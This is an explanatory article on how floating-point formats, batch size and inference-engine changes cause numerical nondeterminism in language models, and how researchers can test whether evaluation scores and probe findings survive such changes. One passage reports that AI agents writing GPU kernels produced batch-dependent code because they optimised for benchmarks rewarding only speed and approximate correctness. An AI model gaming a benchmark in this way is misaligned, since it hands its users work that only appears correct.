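# How Software Versions and Numerical Nondeterminism Affect Interpretability and Evaluation Findings

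## Why the same model can give different numbers

Numerical nondeterminism in a language model means that the same weights and the same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are fixed when training ends. To run the model, software combines them with numbers representing the prompt, through a long series of multiplications and additions, to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Mathematically, each input has only one set of scores, but on a real machine the scores also depend slightly on the graphics processor (GPU), the library version, the number format, and the other requests being processed at the same time.

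These differences rarely matter in everyday chat, but they do in interpretability and evaluation. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its behaviour. Evaluators score a model's answers on a test and compare the score with another model's. Both groups have to decide whether a difference comes from the model or from the software it ran on.

### Number formats and the order of addition

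A floating-point format stores each number in a fixed set of bits: one for the sign, some for the scale (the exponent), and the rest for the significant digits. The exponent bits determine the range of the format, while the bits for the significant digits determine how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The gaps widen as the numbers grow.

| Format | Bits | Significant binary digits | Largest value | Step near 20 | Step just above 256 |
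|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 24 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000002 | 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 16 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.125 | 2 |

Google developed bf16 for its own machine-learning chips. It is in effect fp32 with the last 16 bits cut off, so it covers about the same range in half the memory, which has made it a common choice for running language models. However, it is precise to only two to three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 1.00012, which rounds to exactly 1 in both bf16 and fp16, while fp32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004. A single rounding can be off by up to 0.4 percent in bf16, eight times the limit of 0.05 percent in fp16.

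Rounding after every step makes the result of addition depend on the order. For example, the only numbers bf16 can represent between 256 and 512 are even integers. In (256 + 1) + 1, the first sum is 257, which falls halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds halfway cases to the neighbour whose last stored bit is zero, which here is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. But 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, because 1 + 1 is 2 and bf16 can represent 258 exactly.

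Higher precision makes it rarer for the order of addition to change a sum, but doesn't eliminate the problem. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. In bf16 the results are 1.0078 and 1, while in fp32 they are identical to the bit. When they add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the final bits in both formats.

Modern hardware can reduce the problem by multiplying bf16 numbers, keeping the running total in fp32, and rounding to bf16 only once, at the end. Changing the order of the additions then alters only the last digits of the total, and the final rounding usually removes the difference. But when a total lies almost exactly halfway between two bf16 values, a change in its last digit can change which one it rounds to, and the next stage of the model then receives a number that differs by a whole bf16 step. A model computes so many totals for each token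 that some of them will fall this close to a midpoint.

### From activations to a chosen token

Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers that pass a vector for each token from one layer to the next. The vector a layer computes for a token is an activation, and it typically has thousands of entries. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the last step of the calculation. The software takes the final activation of the last token, *h*, and compares it with a learned vector *wᵢ* for each token *i* in the vocabulary:

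*zᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*

The score *zᵢ* is that token's logit, and *bᵢ* is a learned constant. The product *wᵢ* · *h* is a long sum with one term for each entry of *h*, so its last digits depend on the order in which the terms are added. The same is true of the matrix multiplications in every earlier layer, the attention steps that let one token's activation draw on the tokens before it, and the normalisation steps that rescale each vector. Rounding differences therefore appear in the activations first, and an interpretability study can encounter them even when the generated text stays the same.

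A further formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. A high value flattens the distribution, and a low one concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens. The software can then draw a token at random with these probabilities or always take the token with the highest score, which is greedy decoding. People also call this "temperature zero", although setting *T* to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal note that software usually treats this setting as a special case and typically breaks exact ties by choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary.

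*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases of generation. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate vectors for each, so later steps don't have to recompute them. Decode then produces the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. A single decode step for one user is a small job for a GPU, so servers run the steps of many users' requests together in a batch.

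### Near-ties and diverging texts

Small numerical errors can change the output of greedy decoding only when two tokens nearly tie, because only the ranking of the logits matters. For example, if the two leading logits are 20.05 and 20.00, both round to 20.0 in bf16, where values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. The token with the lower vocabulary number is then chosen. If a different order of addition earlier in the computation had raised the first logit to 20.07, it would have been above the midpoint of 20.0625 and rounded to 20.125, so its token would have been chosen regardless of vocabulary number.

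Yuan and colleagues report two bf16 runs whose answers to the same question diverge. At the point of divergence, one run gives the token "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gives "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. These probabilities correspond to a logit gap of 0.125 in the first run, which is one bf16 rounding step for logits between 16 and 32, and almost zero in the second.

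If no logit moves by as much as half the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, the leading token cannot change, because the leader loses less than half the gap and the runner-up gains less than half. Wu and Xu (2026) prove this, along with tighter bounds, in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, and then measure how often real prompts have margins small enough for the leading token to change. They ran 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and recorded the logits for the first token of the answer. The median margin was 2.31, and only 39 prompts had a margin under 0.25. They compared five configurations in fp16 and bf16 with a run in fp32. The leading token changed on between 7.7 and 23.1 percent of those 39 prompts, depending on the configuration, and on none of the other 461.

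A flip is therefore rare for any single token, but an answer has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and any of them could flip. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, a 1,000-token answer would have only a 37 percent chance of containing no flips. A single flip can change the rest of the answer, because the changed token becomes part of the input for every later token. Token divergence is the point where two runs of the same prompt first contain different tokens.

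Gond and colleagues measured the pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They generated 512 tokens for each of 350 user prompts one request at a time, then repeated the job with requests arriving at six per second and sharing batches. Typically the two versions of an answer agreed for hundreds of tokens, some of them for all 512. After the first difference, agreement mostly ended at once. (Their count compares token with token, so a sentence that says the same thing in other words also counts as a mismatch.)

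Long reasoning answers are harder to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a set of mathematics problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. In bf16, answers diverged between runs on more than 90 percent of the problems, compared with 2.2 percent in fp32. The weights and prompts were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the number format.

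### The Thinking Machines diagnosis

The order of addition can vary even when the user has changed nothing, and the older explanation is timing. A GPU runs many threads at once. If threads add their shares to a common total with an "atomic add", an instruction that guarantees every share is counted but not in which order, the shares are added as the threads finish. The rounding therefore varies from run to run. In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues still attributed the order of operations to thread scheduling.

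*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the timing explanation, which it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, misidentifies the cause. The argument depends on how kernels work. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. He and colleagues write that in a typical forward pass, meaning one trip of the input through all the layers, "there is usually not a single atomic add present" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nowrin's lecture slides explain that with enough rows in a batch, each processor core can add up a whole row by itself. Where several cores do share one sum, the kernel combines their partial results in a fixed order. Running the same kernel twice on the same batch therefore gives bitwise identical output, regardless of the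 order in which the threads finish.

So the forward pass gives the same results each time as long as the shape of the batch stays the same. When the shape changes, the reduction order, which is the order in which a kernel adds up a long list of numbers, can change too. In an example from Nowrin's slides, a matrix multiplication has an output of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Dividing that output into tiles of 128 by 128 creates only 64 separate jobs, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The usual remedy is split-K, which cuts each long sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the partial results at the end. A bigger batch produces more tiles, so the sums don't need to be split. An unchanged row of numbers then goes through a different sequence of additions, with different rounding.

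In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) show an attention kernel, written by an AI agent, that sets the number of pieces by dividing a target number of GPU work blocks by eight times the batch size. For requests with a long stored context, this gives 64 pieces when a request runs alone, 9 in a batch of eight, and 1 in batches of 66 or more. Of 83 published agent-written kernels for which batch dependence is a meaningful question, they found 19 whose output for a fixed input depends on the batch, because such agents optimise for benchmarks that reward only speed and approximate correctness.

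The server's batch size varies with its load, which depends on how many requests other people are sending. The system is deterministic for the operator, since the same set of requests gives the same output, but users can't see the other requests and may get different outputs as the batch size changes. Willison also quotes the post's point that this problem is not specific to GPUs and also affects services running on CPUs or Google's TPUs.

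The missing property is called batch invariance, which Bao and colleagues define formally. Let *K*(*B*) be a kernel's output on a batch *B*, and let an input *x* sit at position *i* in *B* and at position *j* in another batch *B′*. The kernel is batch-invariant if the output for *x*, *K*(*B*)ᵢ, equals *K*(*B′*)ⱼ in every bit, for every *x* and every permissible pair of batches, with hardware and software held fixed. The output for *x* therefore cannot depend on the batch's size, its composition or the position of *x* within it. Composition can matter even when the number of requests stays the same. The inference engine SGLang, for instance, by default fills prefill chunks of up to 8,192 tokens with whatever prompts are waiting. If two 6,000-token prompts share a chunk, the second is cut after 2,192 tokens, so the position of the cut depends on the length of another user's prompt.

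He and colleagues tested the diagnosis on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model. They sent it the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. Nowrin's slides and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) both relay the outcome: 80 distinct completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens and diverging at the 103rd. The most common completion turned up only 78 times, so no version of the answer was anything like the normal one. Then the team swapped in kernels that keep one reduction order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out the same. (How to build such kernels, and what they cost in speed, is a matter for "Running a model deterministically".)

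In the second half of that experiment, fixing the reduction order across batch sizes removed all the variation. If thread timing had been a cause, some variation would have remained. The experiment used only one prompt on one model, but others have repeated the result elsewhere. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the SGLang developers tested Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per condition. In normal operation, a single prompt run at varying batch sizes gave three or four distinct outputs, and a harder test with long shared texts gave as many as 18. With batch-invariant kernels, every condition gave only one distinct output.

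Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts in each of nine configurations, and within each configuration the logits were exactly the same every time. Increasing the batch size from one to 50, with the same engine, GPU and bf16 format, shifted the most affected logit by 0.28 on average and changed the top-ranked token on 1.0 percent of the 500 prompts. That shift is about as large as the one they found when they lowered the precision from fp32 to bf16.

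The older explanation was therefore right about floating-point arithmetic but wrong about concurrency. Fixing a random seed does not control batch size. Forcing operations to run one after another does not help either, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out. PyTorch, the library underneath most of this software, has a setting that requires deterministic algorithms, but a kernel can meet that requirement by giving the same result every time it runs the same batch, and still give a different answer when the batch grows. The most misleading test is to run a prompt twice on an otherwise idle machine, because both runs have a batch size of one and the identical output makes the set-up look reproducible.

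The diagnosis is also limited to the forward pass. Gradient-based methods, including many attribution techniques, also need the backward pass that training uses, where the guarantee is weaker. To make training repeatable, the SGLang developers had to go back to an older version of their attention kernel. The diagnosis also assumes one machine and one software version, because a different GPU or library release can bring kernels with different reduction orders at any batch size. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the step that adds up their partial results can also make the output depend on the batch. Gond and colleagues list one common method for this step, the ring-based all-reduce, as sensitive even to a token's position in a batch of fixed size, whereas standard matrix multiplication is sensitive only to the batch size. Hydari and Iqbal note that routing in mixture-of-experts models,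 which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, can also interact with the rest of the batch. It is mildly reassuring that the model in the Feynman test is a mixture of experts and that invariant kernels were enough to make its output repeat.

### Three sources of change

Two runs can disagree because of rounding, deliberate sampling, or a change in what the software computes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

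Sampling introduces variation deliberately. At a temperature above zero, the software draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose interval contains it. Hydari and Iqbal stress that because a pseudo-random generator is deterministic, a sampled run can repeat exactly, given the same seed, the same sequence of draws and the same probabilities. Fixing the seed removes the variation due to sampling, but rounding can still change the probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The boundary between the second and third intervals is at 0.30, so a draw of 0.2999 selects the second token. If a different batch size changes the rounding and moves that boundary to 0.2998, the same draw selects the third token.

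Rounding can make software produce different results even when it evaluates the same formula on the same input. These differences change which token the model picks mainly when the top candidates have nearly equal scores, and they shrink as numerical precision increases.

The third source is a change in the calculation itself. For example, a new engine may apply a repetition penalty by default (see "Changing the inference engine or upgrading a library"), a chat template may wrap the prompt in different markers, or an upgrade may introduce or fix a bug. In systems that search the web or call tools, a changed search result has the same effect because it changes the model's input. Compressing the weights to 8 bits also belongs here, because the rounding produces a different set of weights, and computing more precisely afterwards does not restore the old ones. Batch-invariant kernels prevent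 none of these changes. *Vosti* (2026), a specification for deterministic inference, notes that such kernels cannot compensate for an engine that supplies a different input.

Rounding can cause differences large enough to look like a bug, so the size of a difference is a poor guide to its cause. Wu and Xu compared two algebraically identical implementations of attention, one that rounds an intermediate matrix to the working format and one that keeps it in fp32. With the model in bf16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08 and the leading token changed on 8.0 percent of prompts. With everything in fp32, the difference fell to 0.00006 and no leading token changed. Repeating the comparison in fp32 is therefore a better test than the size of the gap. If the discrepancy nearly disappears, it came from rounding, whereas one caused by a wrong template or an unwanted penalty will remain at full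 size.

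## Testing whether a result survives a change of software

If the last digit of one number changes, a run has not been reproduced exactly, but its average benchmark score may stay the same. Whether a result survives new software therefore depends on what the researcher claims from it. To test this, a researcher decides what has to stay the same, repeats the study with one thing changed, and compares the runs using a measure that fits the claim.

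### Deciding what must stay the same

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, distinguishes three levels of reproducibility. Bitwise replay requires identical output tokens or bytes. Task-level reproducibility allows different wording as long as the outcomes stay within a stated tolerance. Statistical reproducibility only requires averages to agree within a stated interval over repeated runs. Interpretability studies also depend on numbers inside the model, and both fields draw wider conclusions from their results, so a finer division into five levels is useful:

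| What must stay the same | Claims that need it | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| The bits | One code change caused a bug; an auditor can replay a run exactly | Every stored number is equal |
| The text | This model gives this answer to this prompt | Every output token is equal |
| Each item's verdict | A monitor flags these conversations; a model fails these questions | Hardly more items change than in an ordinary rerun |
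| The average score | A model scores 36 percent; a probe is 94 percent accurate | The difference stays within a tolerance set beforehand |
| The conclusion | Model A beats model B; a component drives a behaviour | The full comparison comes out the same way in both environments |

If two runs match bit for bit, their text, verdicts and averages also match, provided the scoring has not changed. But two runs can produce identical text from slightly different activations, or identical averages from different verdicts.

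A software change can shift every model's average score without changing the conclusion drawn from those scores. If a new engine lowers every average by three points, the ranking stays the same. But if model A leads model B by only half a point, a one-point change in either score can reverse their order. Anyone claiming a ranking therefore has to rerun both models in the new software.

A probe's use determines which of its results must survive a change of software. To support a paper's claim that a model's activations contain information about deception, the probe's average accuracy must survive. If a company uses the same probe to flag individual conversations, its verdicts on those conversations must survive too.

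Verma recommends declaring the level and the tolerance before the run. There are so many levels and measures that a researcher who has seen the results can usually find one on which the results pass.

### Changing one factor and adding a rerun control

If the engine, the GPU and the number format all change together, nobody can tell which one changed the result. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared inference engines using the same fp16 weights, one type of GPU, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. They also applied the chat template themselves so that no engine would add its own, but two engines still inserted an extra start token (see "Changing the inference engine or upgrading a library"). Researchers therefore have reason to log both the settings and the token IDs that actually reach the model.

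Hardware limits can also force two factors to change together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested probes at three batch sizes and in three number formats, mostly on one small GPU. Two of the three models were too big for that GPU in fp32, so their fp32 runs used a larger one. For those models, comparing fp32 with bf16 measures the combined effect of format and GPU. Khatri labels these comparisons separately and doesn't use them to support claims about precision alone.

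Varying one factor at a time also tests only settings near one starting configuration, a limit that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge for their own sweeps in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*. It can miss interactions between factors. For example, a batch-size effect may be large in bf16 and absent in fp32. Khatri ran all nine combinations of batch size and format, which can reveal such interactions, whereas varying each factor separately would have taken five runs.

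The design also needs a rerun control, which repeats the run without deliberately changing anything. When Verma switched the library of attention kernels inside one engine, Qwen3-8B's text changed on 52 to 55 percent of 256 mathematics prompts. Repeated runs with the same library differed on 0.86 percent, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the changes.

The gap can be much narrower. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions and then ran the same command again. The verdict changed on 1.3 percent of questions. Changing the engine, the number of GPUs or the GPU model changed 2.4 to 2.8 percent of verdicts. Without the rerun as a control, a reader would attribute the whole flip rate to the new engine, although about half of it appears when the same command is repeated.

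A control is only useful if it varies as much as normal operation does, so two runs on an idle machine are not enough. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can be compressed before its decisions change, uses a wider control that reruns the uncompressed fp32 model with other batch sizes and row orders. The decision flips in those reruns are the "noise floor" for judging the flips that compression causes.

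The analysis code needs a control too. Khatri retrained and re-evaluated every probe from scratch on the same stored activations and got exactly the same accuracies. The differences between configurations therefore came from the activations, not the probe training. The control used one fixed training seed, so it doesn't show how much a different seed would have changed the probes.

### Measures for comparing two runs

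The **verdict flip rate** is the share of items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If *b* items change the first way and *c* the second, out of *N*, the rate is (*b* + *c*)/*N*. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced this count, which they called "flips", in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* to study compressed models. The count excludes items where one wrong answer replaces another. Including those items would have raised the counts on the paper's multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40 percent.

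**Disagreement with a reference run** includes those items. Pape and colleagues define it as the share of items on which the answer *y* differs from the reference run's answer, whether or not either is correct:

*D* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1(*yᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ*,ref)

In an example from Fang and colleagues, a model picks option D with 8-bit numbers and option C in bf16, when the correct answer is A. Accuracy and the flip rate both miss this change because both answers are wrong. Measuring disagreement catches it, but can also count differences that don't matter. For example, if the answers are computer programs compared as exact strings, two working programs count as disagreeing even if they differ only in the name of one variable. Fang and colleagues average over all pairs of runs so that they don't have to choose one as the reference.

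When the verdict depends only on the answer, the change in accuracy is at most the flip rate, which is at most the disagreement rate.

The **position of first divergence** is the position *k* of the first token that differs between two answers. Pape and colleagues also divide it by the length of the longer answer. Two answers that first differ at token 40 score 0.8 if the longer one has 50 tokens, and 0.01 if it has 4,000. The measure ignores everything after that token, so replacing "so" with "thus" counts as much as replacing "yes" with "no".

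For activations, Khatri uses the **relative distance** ‖*a* − *b*‖/‖*a*‖, where *a* and *b* are the vectors from the two runs and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A distance of 0.01 means the difference is one percent as long as the original vector. The distance doesn't measure the shift's direction, so it can't show whether the shift affects anything that uses the activation. In Khatri's data, bf16 shifts of about 0.01 changed 0.14 percent of probe verdicts but 2.1 percent of the model's next tokens (see "Checking findings from activations, probes and sparse features").

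Relative distance also stops measuring rounding once the texts diverge, because it then compares activations for different tokens. At an early layer, Khatri found distances of around 0.003 where the two runs were processing the same token and around 1 where they were not. An average over all positions would not represent either group. Reporting the groups separately avoids this problem, as does feeding the same finished text through both configurations.

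**Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement for chance. If *pₒ* is the share of items on which two runs agree and *pₑ* is the share expected if each run assigned its labels independently at its usual rates, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*)

Percent agreement can be misleading for monitors that rarely raise an alarm. Suppose two runs each flag 10 of 1,000 conversations, and only 5 of the flagged conversations are the same. The runs agree on 99 percent of conversations, but they would agree on 98.02 percent by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49. Kappa does not show whether the changed verdicts made the monitor more or less accurate, and two runs that make identical mistakes have a kappa of 1.

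### Four outcomes behind one average

Verma recommends sorting the items of a paired comparison into four cells. Here is an invented example for a test with 198 questions:

| | New run right | New run wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old run right** | 53 | 13 | 66 |
| **Old run wrong** | 20 | 112 | 132 |
| **Total** | 73 | 125 | 198 |

The score rose from 33.3 to 36.9 percent, a net gain of 7 questions. Twenty answers became correct and 13 became incorrect, so 33 questions changed, or one in six. If 20 answers had become incorrect instead of 13, the average would have stayed the same even though 40 questions had changed.

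Such cancellation is common. Fang and colleagues moved LLaDA, a model that writes by refining its text in repeated steps, to a different GPU. Its average accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, stayed the same to four decimal places, but 0.63 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Changes from wrong to right roughly offset changes from right to wrong, even though on a four-option test any change spoils a right answer and only one of the three possible changes corrects a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between the two most probable options, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 13.2 percent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of the right ones. The remaining options are also not equally likely, and typically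 more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right.

Dutta and colleagues concluded that developers should judge compression by flips as well as accuracy. Kübler and colleagues object that flips alone cannot show that a model got worse. One 8-bit version of their Llama model flipped 8.7 percent of verdicts with no loss of accuracy. Another, which used 8-bit numbers for attention and its stored vectors, flipped 9.0 percent and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a drop far larger than chance would explain. They add that a flip rate has no natural null hypothesis, since harmless changes cause flips too. A rerun control gives a practical baseline for the number of flips, but showing that average accuracy has changed requires testing whether flips from right to wrong outnumber flips from wrong to right by more than chance would explain.

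Each position is right about a different claim. Flips are a problem in themselves for a drop-in replacement, because users expect the same answers as before. They affect a claim about average ability only if the gains and losses don't balance.

### A significance test on 198 questions

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, so each is worth 0.51 percentage points. Pape and colleagues report several shifts of 3.54 points on it, including the gap between the best and worst engine for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of these shifts is a net difference of seven questions, the same as in the invented table.

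McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions that changed. If the new software makes the model neither better nor worse on average, each changed question is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The 33 changes then behave like 33 tosses of a fair coin, and the exact two-sided p-value for 20 gains is

*p* = 2 × Σ C(33, *k*)/2³³, summed from *k* = 20 to 33, ≈ 0.30

C(33, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 33 changes. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 13 would happen by chance about 30 percent of the time. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test because they check only whether an optimised model is worse. That version gives a p-value of about 0.92 here, where the score rose, and would give 0.15 if there had been 20 losses and 13 gains. The two-sided version is right for a change of engine, because a shift in either direction matters.

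The same net gain can be much stronger evidence if fewer questions changed:

| Gains | Losses | Questions changed | Score change | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3.5% | +3.5 points | 0.016 |
| 9 | 2 | 5.6% | +3.5 points | 0.065 |
| 20 | 13 | 16.7% | +3.5 points | 0.30 |

Two published averages are not enough to tell these cases apart, so Pape and colleagues ask researchers to release the score for each item.

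Without item scores, only an unpaired comparison is possible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and gives the standard error of a score *s* as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N*), which is about 3.4 points for each run in the example. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(3.4² + 3.4²), or about 4.8 points. Pairing the questions reduces it to about 2.9 points, because the 165 questions with the same verdict in both runs add nothing to the difference.

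A p-value of 0.30 does not show that the two engines are equivalent. The paired 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to +9 points, so the data are consistent with both no change and a real improvement of five points. If the tolerance set beforehand was two points either way, the result is inconclusive.

Small tests often miss small differences. In Miller's worked example, which compares two different models on 198 questions, a difference must be at least 13.2 points to be detected 80 percent of the time with one sampled answer per question. Sampling ten answers per question lowers this minimum to 7.5 points. Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop of 0.3 points, but they had more than 20,000 questions.

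These calculations and McNemar's test assume that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same passage, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the effective sample is smaller. For one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error of a score.

### Repeated runs on one engine

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in a score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different attempts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would contain different easy and hard ones. If *A* is the score on a question *x* and ε stands for the randomness of one attempt, then

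Var(*A*) = Varₓ(E_ε[*A*]) + Eₓ[Var_ε(*A*)]

The first term is the data noise and the second is the prediction noise. Rerunning the same questions reveals only the prediction noise, and averaging over many attempts reduces only that noise.

Neither term includes the effect of the engine. An engine's default settings and usual order of addition are the same in every run on that engine, so repeating the run cannot reveal their effect. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with twelve seeds under greedy decoding. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 4B scored 35.86 percent with Hugging Face transformers and 38.89 percent with llama.cpp, and the spread across seeds was 0.00 for both. Someone using only one of these engines would see the same score every time and have no sign of the three-point gap.

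Because the repeats had zero spread, they are enough to show that changing the engine changed the score on these 198 questions, without a significance test. They don't establish a general advantage for llama.cpp, because the gap is a net six questions and the near-ties in a new set of questions might favor the other engine. Claiming that the model performs better on one engine also requires the paired test, preferably on more questions.

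Greedy decoding does not remove data noise and can increase it. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This eliminates the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the same questions cannot reduce that variance.

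## Checking findings from activations, probes and sparse features

Whether a rounding difference in a model's activations affects a finding depends on how the researcher derives the finding from them. A weighted sum of an activation's entries changes only slightly when the entries change slightly, but if the method ranks candidates and keeps the top few, the same small change can put a different candidate on the list.

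### How far activations move

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, a smaller open model from Google, on film-review sentences, text messages and TruthfulQA questions. The runs covered batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, fp16 and bf16, with activations from four layers for the last token of the prompt and for the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. At the last prompt token both runs have processed the same text, so any difference comes from the arithmetic. The median relative distances there were:

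| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | no valid run |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| Format, from fp32 to bf16 | 0.010 (GPU also changed) | 0.0085 (GPU also changed) | 0.0044 |

Changing the batch size shifted the activations about eight times as much in bf16 as in fp16, which matches the ratio of the two formats' rounding errors.

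In Gemma, the only model whose fp32 and bf16 runs used the same GPU, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations 11 percent further than converting the model from fp32 to bf16 did. A researcher who hesitates to move a study to bf16 therefore has as much reason to keep the batch size fixed after switching. The difference is slight and comes from one small model, and Khatri doesn't present it as a general property of bf16.

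The exact zeros for Llama and Qwen in fp32 don't generalise either. Those runs used a larger GPU than the Gemma runs, so either the model or the GPU could explain the difference from Gemma. Exact agreement depends on which kernels the software uses for a given batch shape, and no number format guarantees it.

The distances between activations at batch sizes 4 and 8, 8 and 16, and 4 and 16 were roughly equal in all 224 comparisons outside fp32. If larger batches pushed the activations steadily in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 would be about the sum of the other two. Changing the batch size in effect produces a new set of rounding errors, so there is no constant offset for a researcher to subtract. The errors also grew little with depth, with deeper layers typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the earliest one measured.

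### Probes on the prompt

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of the input or output. Khatri trained 768 probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, or spam from other text messages. Some were linear, and others were small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations in one format at batch size 4, then tested it on activations from every other valid combination of format and batch size.

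At the last prompt token, accuracy did not change in 74 percent of 1,392 such tests and never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. Across all kinds of change combined, 0.076 percent of individual verdicts flipped. Changing only the batch size flipped 0.14 percent of verdicts in bf16, 0.018 percent in fp16, and none of 201,960 in fp32. The fp32 total includes verdicts on generated tokens.

The arithmetic of a linear probe explains most of this stability. The probe multiplies the activation *a* by learned weights *w* and adds a constant:

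*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*

A linear probe with weights *w* computes a score *s* from an activation vector *a* and assigns one label if *s* is positive and the other if *s* is negative. If rounding changes *a* by δ, the score changes by *w* · δ, which is at most ‖*w*‖‖δ‖ in magnitude. The label can flip only if the score was within that distance of zero. For example, a shift of 0.05 can change the sign of a score of 0.03 but not of a score of 2. When a probe is good at its task, few inputs score near zero.

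The same bf16 noise changed far more next tokens than probe classifications because even a small numerical difference can change the next token when the top candidates are nearly tied.

The probes were stable because of their margins, so a probe with many scores near its threshold would be less stable under the same noise. Khatri found that the noise tended to be largest in the directions where the activations vary most. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the noise falls in directions the probes ignore.

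### Probes on generated text

Verdicts changed far more often when the probes used activations from generated tokens. The next table gives the share of verdicts that flipped between two runs, separately for items whose tokens matched at every recorded position and items whose tokens differed at one or more positions.

| Token used by the probe | All items | Tokens matched | Tokens differed |
|---|---|---|---|
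| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Where the tokens matched, the flip rate stayed close to its level at the prompt, but where they differed, between 12.5 and 15.8 percent of verdicts had flipped by the 20th token, whichever change of format or batch size had caused the difference. Rounding therefore affected the verdicts mainly by changing the text. Changing the batch size made the two runs' tokens differ at the 20th token in 25 percent of cases in bf16, 3.6 percent in fp16 and none in fp32.

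The probes were about as accurate on diverged text as on matching text, so the new wording was not harder to classify. But their input was different and their margins were narrower. Accuracy fell from 94.6 percent at the prompt to 87.7 percent at the 20th token even on items whose text matched.

In these tests, the probes were still classifying the original review or message, so the correct answer never depended on the generated text. A flip therefore always meant that one of the two runs was wrong. But when a monitor checks a model's answers for deception, the correct verdict may change if the model writes something else, so a raw flip rate would mix justified changes with errors.

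Average accuracy barely reflects these changes in verdicts. At the 20th token, 2.76 percent of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because 6,671 flips went one way and 6,813 went the other. Cohen's kappa between runs was still 0.94. A company running such a monitor would see about the same number of alarms, but some would be for different conversations.

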